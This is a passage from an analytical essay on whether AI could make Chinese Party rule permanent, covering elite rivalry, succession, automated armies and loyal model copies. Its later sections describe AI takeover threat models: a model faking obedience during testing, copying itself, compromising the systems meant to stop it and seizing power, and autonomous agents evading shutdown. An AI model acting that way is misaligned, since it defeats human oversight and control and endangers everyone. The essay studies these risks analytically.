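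Growth has not forced the Party to loosen its control, though one failed forecast doesn't refute a general tendency, and South Korea and Taiwan also relied on American protection, which China never did. Many scholars thought the Party faced what the political scientist Samuel Huntington called the king's dilemma, in which a ruler must keep tight control and stagnate or loosen it and risk losing power. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) describes how the Party escaped by letting entrepreneurs and scientists travel, trade and exchange ideas while keeping politics closed. The Party also shifted towards more selective and less violent repression in much of China, though hardly in Xinjiang after 2016.

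AI wealth might do even less for democracy than this growth did. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart thought that education and specialised work, not money alone, made people more able to organise and bargain. If money were enough, he says in a passage Ross quotes, Kuwait and Libya would be model democracies. People in an AI economy might still be well educated, but the government would no longer depend on their skills.

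### Rivals and heirs

Every ruler also has colleagues who want his job, and abundance wouldn't end that rivalry because there can be only one general secretary. Senior Party figures have been purged even though they already had enough to live on. Mao's first chosen successor, Liu Shaoqi, died in custody. The second, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country after an alleged coup plot. Deng forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, and Zhao spent the rest of his life under house arrest. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two generals directly under Xi on the military commission.

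Rivalry among leaders affects ordinary people because leaders recruit them as allies. In late 1978 Deng was competing with Hua Guofeng, Mao's successor, and at first he welcomed posters on Beijing's Democracy Wall that criticised the Mao era. Once Deng was stronger, police arrested Wei Jingsheng, who had written that he might become a dictator. A leader who had nothing to fear from the public might still suppress criticism because a colleague could use it.

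A dictator now needs supporters to run the state and put down revolts, and they can abandon him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that he could do without them if AI did these jobs and followed his orders. Members of the Politburo would then lose their leverage, just as dockworkers would. They might see this coming and insist that no one person control the AI, though the limits that Mao's successors put on the leader did not restrain Xi.

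An automated army could also make coups easier. A plotter today has to win over many officers without anyone betraying him. If the army were automated, he might need only a hidden instruction in its software or the help of a few engineers. A leader who knew this would have good reason to distrust everyone with access to the army's computers, and he might purge more people than Xi does now.

Succession makes this worse. If a leader doesn't name an heir, his colleagues may fight over the job, but naming one creates a rival. Xi is 73 and has no obvious heir. In September 2025 a microphone in Beijing caught him telling Vladimir Putin that people might live to 150 this century. If AI produced medicine that made this possible, the Party could avoid a succession for decades, but that would also delay the kind of change that followed Mao's death.

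### How rule could become permanent

Dictatorships have usually ended because the leader died, his guards deserted him, his subjects revolted or foreigners defeated him. AI could make all of these less likely to end the regime.

Human guards change their minds, and new recruits may not share the convictions of the old ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, each exactly as loyal as the first. Surveillance and reliable lie detection would expose plotters before they could act. The regime might also shape its subjects' preferences so that their children never wanted a different government.

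The regime's last protection would be the absence of any rival. While other great powers exist, a regime that stops learning can fall behind or lose a war, and its people can compare their lives with those of foreigners. A world government would have no competitors to expose its mistakes, so its constitution could last extremely long. This is the main reason a decisive strategic advantage would be much more dangerous than a large lead.

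Permanence would be harder to arrange than this suggests. A saved model would not improve, and engineers who updated it would have to check its loyalty again. The Party would also have to decide what the model should be loyal to. If the model served Xi personally, nobody would know what it should do when he died. If it served whoever was general secretary, a successor could still reform the system, as Deng did.

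If the model served a written doctrine, it might turn against a leader who departed from it. If Mao had left an army of machines built to follow his writings, they might have arrested Deng for breaking up the communes, and later leaders would have had no way to correct Mao's mistakes. Leaders who want the freedom to change policy have a strong reason not to build such machines, but a leader near the end of his life who cared more about his legacy than his successors' freedom might build them anyway.

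### Machines that might not obey

All these ways of entrenching a regime depend on AI that obeys. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies to AI that acts on its own. His example is software agents that run on decentralised networks and control their own money and computing power. No single government can easily shut these agents down, and laws and sanctions don't work on them because they aren't legal persons and can't be deterred by punishment.

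This is a better argument about courts than about the Party, which rarely depends on courts to get its way. The Party can cut off a data centre's electricity without proving that anyone broke the law. But an AI that had taken over the army and the police would be much harder to shut down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a capable model might fake obedience during testing and seize power later, once it had copied itself and compromised the systems designed to stop it.

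Dictatorship could make this danger worse. In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that an AI could take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy, because it would need to manipulate only one suspicious leader. This could happen without the leader noticing. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who formally make decisions but rely on AI to tell them what their options are, and the Politburo could end up in the same position.

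A similar objection applies to forecasts that treat AI as the new oil. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that develops this comparison, thought it assumed that AI progress would stop at a convenient point, where machines could do every job but were not dangerous. Unlike oil, advanced AI might try to overthrow the rulers it enriches. If the commenter is right, a secure Party might rule through obedient machines only briefly, or never.

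The Party's obvious defence is to keep people in charge of the machines, like the officials Victor Shih expects it to post beside them. These people would need the power to stop an AI that disobeyed the Party, and unless the Party found a way to prevent it, they could also use that power to stop an AI that was obeying an order to fire on a crowd.
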